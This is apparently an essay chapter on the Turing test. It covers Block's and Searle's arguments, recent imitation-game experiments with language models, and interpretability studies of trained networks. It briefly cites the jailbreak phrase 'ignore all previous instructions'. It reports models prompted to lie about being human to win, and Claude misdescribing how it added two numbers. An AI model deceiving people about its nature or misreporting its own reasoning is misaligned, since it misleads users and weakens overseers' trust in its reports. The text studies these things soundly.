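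Block's machine relies on there being only a finite number of different conversations that people can type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the character consistent, they might ask each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. It can keep this up for an hour, whatever the interrogator types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

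If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence of his own brilliance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

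This conclusion is much weaker than Searle's. Block allows that Martians could think even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, even though people built it. He also thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. His machine isn't intelligent because it only searches a list, with no internal model of anything it talks about. His argument doesn't depend on any assumption about consciousness.

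*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. The machine might fail when asked about the news, since a store completed last year contains nothing about this morning. Block reasonably replied that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. And if the interrogator tells the machine what happened, the store already contains a sensible reaction.

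### How large the store would be

Suppose that the interrogator chooses from 10,000 words and types 20 of them. There are 10,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible inputs is

10,000^20 = (10^4)^20 = 10^80.

The first turn would require roughly 10^80 replies, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if the machine could store one reply on every atom, it would have no atoms left for a second turn of the same length, which would require 10^160 replies.

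Most of these inputs are gibberish, but leaving them out would still leave too many to store. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. At 100 bytes each, the replies to those would take up 100 petabytes, which a large data centre can hold. But a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10^1500 ways. Block also describes a version that stores a single reply at each point, so that only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities, which reduces the number to 10^750.

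Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, where a bit is one choice between two equally likely options. The 5-bit figure is low because English is predictable. A 20-word sentence then carries 100 bits, so there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sentences. This is close to Block's estimate of the number of grammatical ones.

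At this rate, speech carries 16.7 bits a second. Each bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a test of *t* seconds has about 2^(16.7*t*) of them. Shieber let the machine fill the universe and store one bit in every cube with sides of about 10^-35 metres, far smaller than any known particle. It would then hold about 2^610 bits. Dividing 610 by 16.7 gives a limit of about 37 seconds on the test, and a universe ten times as wide would add less than one second. The limit falls to 27 seconds when he allows for the time signals need to cross the store. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

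### What a buildable machine must do

A machine that converses for longer than this has to compress and generalise, using the same procedure for many different inputs, including ones nobody prepared it for. A single rule that answers all gibberish with "What do you mean?" would replace nearly all of the 10^80 entries. But that rule fails if the interrogator later asks the machine to repeat the gibberish, so the machine also needs to remember what people say to it. Each such change replaces stored answers with something more like an ability.

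In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) makes the criterion whether a machine can reply sensibly to anything without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He admits that no number of passes would logically prove this, but argues that the chance of error soon becomes negligible. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible questions has about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random, and about a 1 in 10^27 chance of handling more than 750 out of 1,000. However, real interrogators don't choose questions at random, so a machine that is good at the questions people usually ask could do better than it would on a random sample.

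None of this refutes Block's claim about what intelligence is. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, and Shieber agrees that it is. If intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly, the machine would be intelligent in any universe large enough to hold it, and that still seems wrong.

The size of the store is also a poor guide to which shortcuts a real machine uses. Block noted that people in long tests get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a modest store with tricks like ELIZA's. A brief chat may not distinguish such a machine from one with a general grasp of its subject, but examining its inner workings would.

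Searle's argument doesn't depend on the size of the rulebook. However compact and general the rules were, the man would still be matching shapes. Block similarly suggested that a computer that worked out a person's every response from a complete theory of her psychology might not be thinking. Such a computer wouldn't need an impossibly large store. But according to Shieber, Block had come to think by 2002 that this suggestion went too far.

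### From proof to evidence

Even if both thought experiments succeed, passing the Turing test can still count as evidence of understanding, as Oppy and Dowe hold. Searle similarly wrote that if a robot behaved like a human over a wide enough range, it would be rational to assume that it had a mind until we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that passing the Turing test should count as evidence of this kind. The strength of that evidence depends on how often systems that understand would pass and how often systems that don't would.

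Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20% chance that a system understands, in whichever sense we have chosen. Suppose that 50% of systems that understand would pass, and 5% of systems that don't understand would pass. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 understand, and 100 of them pass. Of the 800 that don't understand, 40 pass. So 100 of the 140 that pass understand, and a pass raises the probability of understanding from 20% to about 71%.

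Now suppose that developers train the systems to imitate human conversation, and that 40% of those without understanding pass as a result. That makes 320 passes by systems without understanding, plus the same 100 by systems with it. The probability that a system that passes has understanding is then 100 out of 420, or about 24%. The interrogator could see an identical transcript in both cases.

| Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without understanding | Passes with understanding | Passes without understanding | Probability of understanding after a pass |
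|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 320 | 24% |
| 80% | 40% | 160 | 320 | 33% |

In the last row, such training also helps the systems that do understand, as it probably would. A pass then counts for a little more, but still far less than without the training. How much a pass counts depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which falls from 10 to 1 in the first row to 2 to 1 in the last.

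### Systems that learned from human text

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews give a reason to think the second rate is high for language models. A system trained on human text can reproduce the signs of a mental capacity without having the capacity, because the text is full of those signs. Their argument is about the capacity to feel. It casts doubt on a language model's descriptions of pain as evidence of feeling, but not on a crab's guarding of an injured leg, because the crab didn't learn that behaviour from human text.

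Novelli's own proposal for detecting feelings in machines runs into this problem. He observes that psychopaths often misuse moral language. One prison inmate, for example, said that the man he had murdered had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". Novelli thinks psychopaths make such mistakes because they lack the feelings that normally go with the words, so a machine that used moral words competently would give us some evidence that it had those feelings. The Google chat program he quotes answered "the fact that you have a child" when someone asked it what was immoral, so it would have failed this test.

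Today's language models discuss morality fluently, so they would do much better on this test. But they learned moral words from people who had the feelings. The inmates show that humans without certain feelings tend to misuse the words, but we can infer little from this about a network trained on an enormous number of correct uses. Novelli could answer that psychopaths also grow up hearing the words used correctly, yet still misuse them. That is a reason not to dismiss the evidence entirely, though a language model gets far more practice at predicting what people say.

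The argument from imitation is much weaker for abilities that consist in doing something. A program that imitates a good translator on every new text is translating. Suppose someone invents a new card game, explains the rules to a language model and asks for the best move in several difficult positions. The model can't find the answers in descriptions of other people playing the game. If it keeps choosing well, it probably has some internal model of the game, and it may have learned to build such models because that was the most efficient way to predict human text.

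On tasks like this, the second pass rate can be low even for a system trained to imitate, so success is strong evidence of an internal model. It is much weaker evidence that the system consciously understands meaning, because nobody knows of a task that only a conscious system could do.

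## The experiments in which language models passed the Turing test

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were the first language models to pass a three-party Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person in 73% of its games. The two cognitive scientists released their first results in 2025 and added a longer test before the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

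### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had five minutes to question both. The interrogator then chose the witness who seemed human and gave a reason. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, and a typical round contained eight messages.

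GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The longer set, a persona prompt, also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison, they included Weizenbaum's ELIZA from the 1960s and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona.

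| Witness | Wins with students | Wins with online participants | Wins in all games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 185 of 254 | 72.8% |
| LLaMa with persona prompt | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 139 of 247 | 56.3% |
| LLaMa without it | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 47 of 123 | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 50 of 141 | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 31 of 133 | 23.3% |
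| GPT-4o without it | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 27 of 125 | 21.6% |

Even without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast, though not the 50% that people now expect. Every machine did worse against the students, and Jones and Bergen suggest this was because students could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Most students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

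### What the win rates can establish

Suppose that interrogators had no idea which witness was GPT-4.5 and simply guessed. The model would then win about 127 of its 254 games, give or take some luck. The standard deviation of the number of wins is

√(254 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8 games,

which makes the standard error of the win rate about 3.1 percentage points. Guessing would produce between 111 and 143 wins about 95% of the time. GPT-4.5 won 185, which is more than seven standard errors above half. Each interrogator met this model only once, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

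The interrogators therefore noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have identified the human 73% of the time, so one could argue that GPT-4.5 failed a test of indistinguishability. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and one real person might regularly beat another. That seems a fair answer, because we wouldn't say that the more convincing person had failed.

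LLaMa won 139 of its 247 games (56%), which is 15.5 more than guessing would give on average. That difference is almost exactly two standard errors, the usual borderline for calling a difference real. But the 56% is an average across two groups. LLaMa won 45% of its games with students, which is within the range expected from guessing, and 65% with online participants, which is clearly above it.

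A win rate near 50% is harder to interpret than one of 73%, because interrogators who chose at random to finish sooner would produce it against any machine. The experiment therefore needed a control that attentive interrogators could detect. That control, ELIZA, won 31 of 133 games, about six standard errors below half, so the interrogators were attentive enough to catch a poor imitation. Carelessness alone can't explain LLaMa's result with the students.

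Small experiments also give imprecise results. In 7 of the 10 rounds in *Who are you?* (2026), interrogators picked an AI system impersonating a particular person. That is nearly GPT-4.5's win rate, but ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%.

The side-by-side format also affects what a pass rate means. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human, so a pass rate of 50% doesn't mean that the machine did as well as a person. Jones and Bergen, in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of such games, while real people passed in 66%. In a three-party game, the interrogator decides which of two witnesses is the human, so a machine that wins half its games has done as well as the people it played against.

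### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 205 online participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, which gave interrogators more time to detect the models. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

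Both language models passed again, since interrogators did not identify the human more often than chance when playing against either one. But GPT-5's result was only just above the range expected from guessing, and because it is a different model, the result doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its 73% over fifteen minutes. LLaMa and ELIZA played in both tests, and both did worse with online participants in the longer one. LLaMa fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, but longer games had also gone with better detection of LLaMa in the five-minute test, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little.

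### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

The interrogators in San Diego mostly made small talk, rather than asking about chess, sums and sonnets as Turing had imagined. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most common kind of reason interrogators gave for their verdicts was the witness's style of writing (27%), such as a typo or a turn of phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%), though some could only say that one witness felt right.

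Interrogators often asked about the weather or about human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models can easily imitate such answers because their training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model disregard its instructions. However, few people tried these methods, and those who did may have been better interrogators in other ways.

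Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. A modern machine therefore has to hide knowledge, much as Turing's machine had to slow down its arithmetic. Interrogators' expectations of AI also helped ELIZA. Some judged it to be human because it was sarcastic, or because, as one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

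Experience with chatbots made no consistent difference. In their earlier two-party test, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at detecting GPT-4. In the three-party test, neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in both groups of participants.

### What depends on the persona prompt

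The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. The prompt didn't alter the network, and playing a shy student who likes memes requires no better grasp of any subject, so a difference in understanding can't explain the gap. The win rates at the bottom of the table don't track understanding either. GPT-4o can discuss a novel or write a computer program, while ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences, yet interrogators picked them as the human about equally often. GPT-4o had no persona in these games, but with one it had convinced interrogators 77% of the time in another of Jones and Bergen's two-party tests.

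Jones and Bergen think a machine can still pass if people have to tell it how to behave, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and because developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Their argument is convincing as far as the machine's abilities go. A person can't turn ELIZA into a plausible teenager by describing one to it, whereas GPT-4.5 could play the part while answering questions that nobody had prepared it for.

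But the researchers chose the persona that the models played. The shorter instructions stated the goal exactly, and the models given them still fell short. Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like" than to do it. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

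### A Finnish test in which the model wrote its own part

A newer model was also able to write the persona prompt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) told ChatGPT 5.2 about their planned experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt. The prompt described a Finn between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, sometimes forgets details or answers evasively, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. It also advised the imitator to seem credible as an ordinary person, not intelligent or helpful. The researchers used this prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer. They didn't test the model without a persona, so the study can't show how much the prompt helped, but it suggests that only some models have the weakness Bergen described.

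The two researchers expected the model to fail and registered that prediction in advance. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. In earlier imitation games between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

Thirty-six people took part in May 2026, each as a judge and a witness at the same time. Each judge sent the same question to a person and to the model, compared the answers, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Of the 36 verdicts, 17 (47%) were correct and 16 (44%) were incorrect. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had given them the lowest confidence rating.

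The study had only 33 decided verdicts, of which 52% were correct, with a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly lie between about 35% and 69%, so the study can't rule out that Finnish judges have a modest ability to detect the model. It also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could detect a machine at all.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, they cited colloquial language as evidence that a witness was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness advised worrying less about what others think, and the other recommended exercise, and Bitcoin at 18. The judge ignored the advice and based the decision on a missing comma and a casual verb form.

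This rule was reasonable, because language had consistently been the most accurate clue in imitation games between groups of people. Outsiders rarely master the way a community talks. The rule failed because the model had mastered at least enough of it for a few short answers. Judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

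In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) ran a pilot study in which climbers could ask any question they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model handled the slang and the facts, but was unconvincing about bodily experience, including fear and the discipline of training. This seems to contradict the San Diego finding that questions about human experience work badly. The results may differ because climbers have been frightened on a rock face themselves and can recognise a generic description, while most people have no special standard for judging an answer about the weather. Another possible explanation is that models have improved since ChatGPT-4, which is now old.

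### Tests that language models failed

People easily detected language models in two earlier three-party tests. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) set no time limit and used GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. In 37 games, only one interrogator took it for the human. The paper also describes the experiment in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Restrepo Echavarria, 2025), where interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games, each seven minutes long.

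Giunti (2025), in a critical analysis with the same main title, objects that so little data can't support a general conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test, and argues that the two-party and three-party forms are both valid. Ten games are too few to measure a win rate precisely, but they are enough to show that these interrogators weren't guessing, since random guesses would be right nine or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. Other interrogators, or another prompt, might have produced a different result.

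Restrepo Echavarria reports that ChatGPT-4 failed because the interrogators thought its intellectual abilities exceeded those of an individual human. A persona prompt corrects this by making the model casual, brief and a little ignorant. Part of the rise in win rate from 10% to 73% therefore came from hiding abilities that the earlier models already had.

Temtsin and colleagues criticise the tests with limits of 5 and 15 minutes. More time could well help, but a time limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, although the judges asked only about five questions each. The tests also used different models, instructions and participants, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

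Changing the setting can also make detection easier. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in three-minute group chats of four, without telling anyone how many of the others were human. Seventeen people took part, and their judgements were 72% accurate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversations, human judges correctly judged 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine. Speech also requires the machine to sound human, which Turing deliberately left out of his test, so passing a typed test doesn't show that a machine would pass a spoken one.

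### Signs that judges miss

An interrogator may fail to identify a machine because its text contains nothing that distinguishes it from human text, or because the interrogator overlooks or misreads the signs that are there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed a study to separate these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*.

The researchers used short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character meant or thought. People and GPT models wrote answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones so that judges couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. They then paired 119 human answers with answers from GPT-4, and 120 with answers from GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair of answers, and was asked to identify either the human answer or the AI answer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also did this task, each on the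 pairs that included its own answers.

To test whether the text contained signs of its source, the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. They measured the judges' performance by sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing and negative for judges who are wrong more often than right. For a judge who favours neither the first nor the second answer, a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct choices, and 2 to about 84%.

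| Measure | GPT-4 text | GPT-5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| People asked to find the AI answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People asked to find the human answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| GPT model asked to find the AI answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| GPT model asked to find the human answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |

GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones than GPT-4's, but a classifier using twelve crude features could still identify more than nine in ten. People did far worse than the classifier. They still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4 because its answers were unusually long. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typos than human ones. When the task was to find the AI answer, people who often used chatbots had higher sensitivity and gave more weight to these newer signs.

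The study used single written answers, not conversations, and the researchers didn't ask the models to pass as human. A persona prompt that calls for slang and short replies might remove the signs that the classifier used. It is therefore unclear whether signs of the source survived in the games that the models won.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote, gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego games and asked which witness was human. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in wording, was right 89.4% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 77.9% and 75.9%. The human interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games, and in 39.9% of those where the machine had a persona prompt.

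So the text did contain signs that a machine had written it. The persona prompt made the language models less accurate judges too. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0%, but GPTZero's hardly changed. However, GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. The automated judges were newer than the models they judged, and some may have been trained on text from those models, so their scores might be lower against current models.

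Zhao and colleagues' finding weakens the claim that machines have become indistinguishable from people, but it doesn't show that the machines failed to understand the stories. Every answer in the study was correct, and denser punctuation is not evidence of whether GPT-5 grasped the irony in a story. Similarly, a Danish doctor's accent may reveal where she grew up, but not how well she understands medicine.

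Experts might learn to use some of these signs. The interrogators in San Diego were laypeople, and Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying for correct verdicts, and letting people practise with feedback. Such a test would be useful for anyone trying to stop fraud. It would be stricter than the game Turing had in mind, because he said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts, as Temtsin and colleagues note.

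### Humanlikeness or social competence

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. More precisely, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from their idea of a machine. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. A simulated shy student who uses slang well may fit the interrogator's idea of a human better than a real student who answers in a hurry. It also means that results can change as people learn what to expect from machines, even if the machines stay the same.

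Segersven and Henttonen also reject the test as a general measure of intelligence, but they put more weight on what passing requires. They think a successful imitator displays credible membership of a particular social world, which people normally learn only by living in it. They also think Searle and Block underestimated how much competence fluent conversation takes. A model that plays a young Finn has to answer unexpected questions in a suitable tone, without revealing knowledge that such a person wouldn't have.

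Jones and Bergen give some support to this view when they argue that a machine can't pass by tricks alone. They say that a machine may lose because of a superficial fault, but to win it must seem more human than half of its human rivals. Their argument is weaker because many interrogators judged style rather than the whole performance, and the Finnish judges often gave more weight to a casual verb form than to the content of an answer. If people choose this way, a machine with a better trick can beat a person who has every other human quality.

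Still, a trick of style works only if the rest of the conversation is convincing. ELIZA's rudeness appealed to some interrogators, but it lost more than three-quarters of its games. The models that passed could hold a sensible conversation for 15 minutes, which takes substantial competence with language. The games are weaker evidence that these systems had an internal model of what they talked about, because small talk seldom requires one. A persona prompt can also raise the pass rate of systems that lack such a model, which makes a pass less informative, as in the calculation with the 1,000 imagined systems. Interrogators who decide by typos also collect no evidence about whether a witness is conscious.

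The games give even less reason to trust a model's opinions. In 19% of them the interrogator asked whether the witness was human, and a machine had to lie to win. The prompt that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test included an instruction to lie. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it. GPT-4.5 was playing an introverted 19-year-old, so an interrogator who asked for its view on a moral question would have heard an answer that suited that persona.

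## What has been found inside trained networks

Block held that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies, which the interrogator in a Turing test can't see. Researchers can study this process directly in a neural network. Each unit outputs a number, called its activation, which they can record and change while the network runs. A well-known experiment did this with a small network that had learned a board game without being shown a board.

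### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and its only task was to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that the tokens stood for places on a grid. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time in games it hadn't seen, compared with 93% for an untrained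 copy.

Stored answers can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves. The researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board with a probe

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a separate program that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. They ran games through the network, stopped after some move and recorded the 512 activations in one layer. An ordinary program computed the true position from the moves. The researchers used many pairs of activations and positions to train the probe to predict whether each square was empty, black or white, then tested it on positions they had left out of the training.

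They tried two kinds of probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can only find information that the network stores in a simple form. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can combine the activations in more complicated ways. These were the lowest error rates in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
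| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because a powerful enough probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves. An untrained network passes on such traces too, so the probe should also succeed on one, but it made 15 times as many errors.

The failure of the linear probes still left some doubt. Beckmann and Queloz compare the case to a climate simulation with no variable for the jet stream. An expert could find the jet stream in the simulation's activity, but nobody would say the program understands jet streams.

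A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely removed this doubt by changing what the probes tested for. The first probes had tested for black and white discs, but the network has to predict moves for each player in turn. Linear probes could read nearly every square correctly when they tested instead for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

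### Changing the board

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Someone could estimate how busy a restaurant is from the temperature of its kitchen, but the cooks don't decide what to make by looking at a thermometer. If you warmed the kitchen with a heater, no extra meals would come out. To show that the network used its board, Li and colleagues had to change the board and see whether the predicted moves changed with it:

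1. They gave the network part of a game and chose one square to alter, for example by turning a white disc black.
2. They adjusted the activations in a middle layer, in small steps, until the probe reported the altered board. The network's weights stayed the same.
3. They let the next layer do its calculation. This sometimes restored the original disc, because the layer also drew on information from earlier in the game, so they repeated the adjustment in every remaining layer.
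4. They compared the predicted moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Each small step follows the formula

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step.

The researchers did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game. They counted an error whenever the network missed a legal move or predicted an illegal one. Judged against the altered boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered position, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

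Changing the activations made the network predict moves that suited the new position, even when that position could never have come up in training. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because if the activations had merely happened to reflect the board, changing them should have had no effect or produced random mistakes.

The network also uses more than this internal board. Beckmann and Queloz describe later work that found rules for particular squares, as well as units that track how far the game has progressed. The network seems to rely less on its board near the end of a game, possibly because simple shortcuts are enough when few squares are left. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found similar internal boards in larger language models trained on the game. But Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, so success there doesn't show that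 a model can keep track of a hospital ward.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Chatbots are much larger and harder to examine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then checked their findings by changing features in Claude itself. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

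When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two methods at once. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. This explanation is right about the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the estimate and includes a carrying step that the tracing did not show. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add separately, without anyone describing the method to it.

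### Can people trust the reasons a model gives?

A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer, because the model may only be giving the explanation a person would typically give.

A model's explanation of its answer can also be accurate. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision and explained that the signs pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Tracing Claude's internal computation showed that features for preeclampsia had contributed to the answer before the word "preeclampsia" appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which would fit a different diagnosis.

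In another case, a man was short of breath and had swollen ankles. Claude recommended asking about chest pain and gave a long medical justification, but the researchers couldn't tell from the tracing whether that reasoning had produced the recommendation. All of these explanations sound sensible, so a reader couldn't know which one was inaccurate.

These examples don't show how often models misdescribe their reasoning, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. People also misdescribe their own rules. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), participants said how much of an object must be a certain colour before they would call it that colour, and then judged pictures. They overestimated the threshold they used. At some points only about 30% of their judgements matched their stated rule, but over 80%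 matched a threshold the researchers inferred from the judgements. People therefore followed a fairly consistent rule but misstated its threshold. The image-and-text models in the study did not follow their stated rules in this way.

Changing the facts of a case is a better check on a model's value judgement than asking for its reasons. Suppose a model gives the hospital bed to the 71-year-old woman and says her greater need decided it. A doctor could rewrite the case so that her chance of surviving without the bed is 70% instead of 20%, the same as the man's, and ask again in a new conversation. If the model still chooses her and still cites her greater need, need probably wasn't the reason.

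### Correct definitions and wrong examples

While the Othello and addition studies looked for mechanisms behind correct answers, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examined failures that such answers can hide. The paper names the problem after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't fit the scheme.

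Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal the misunderstanding. If a model can answer those questions correctly and still fail at other questions about the subject, an exam designed for people doesn't show that the model understands it.

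They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Whenever a definition was correct, the researchers asked the model to use the concept:

- When models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, about 28% of their answers were wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The paper doubles this error rate and reports it as 0.55.
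- When they had to produce an example that met certain conditions, 40% of their answers were wrong. Claude 3.5 did best, with 23%, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.
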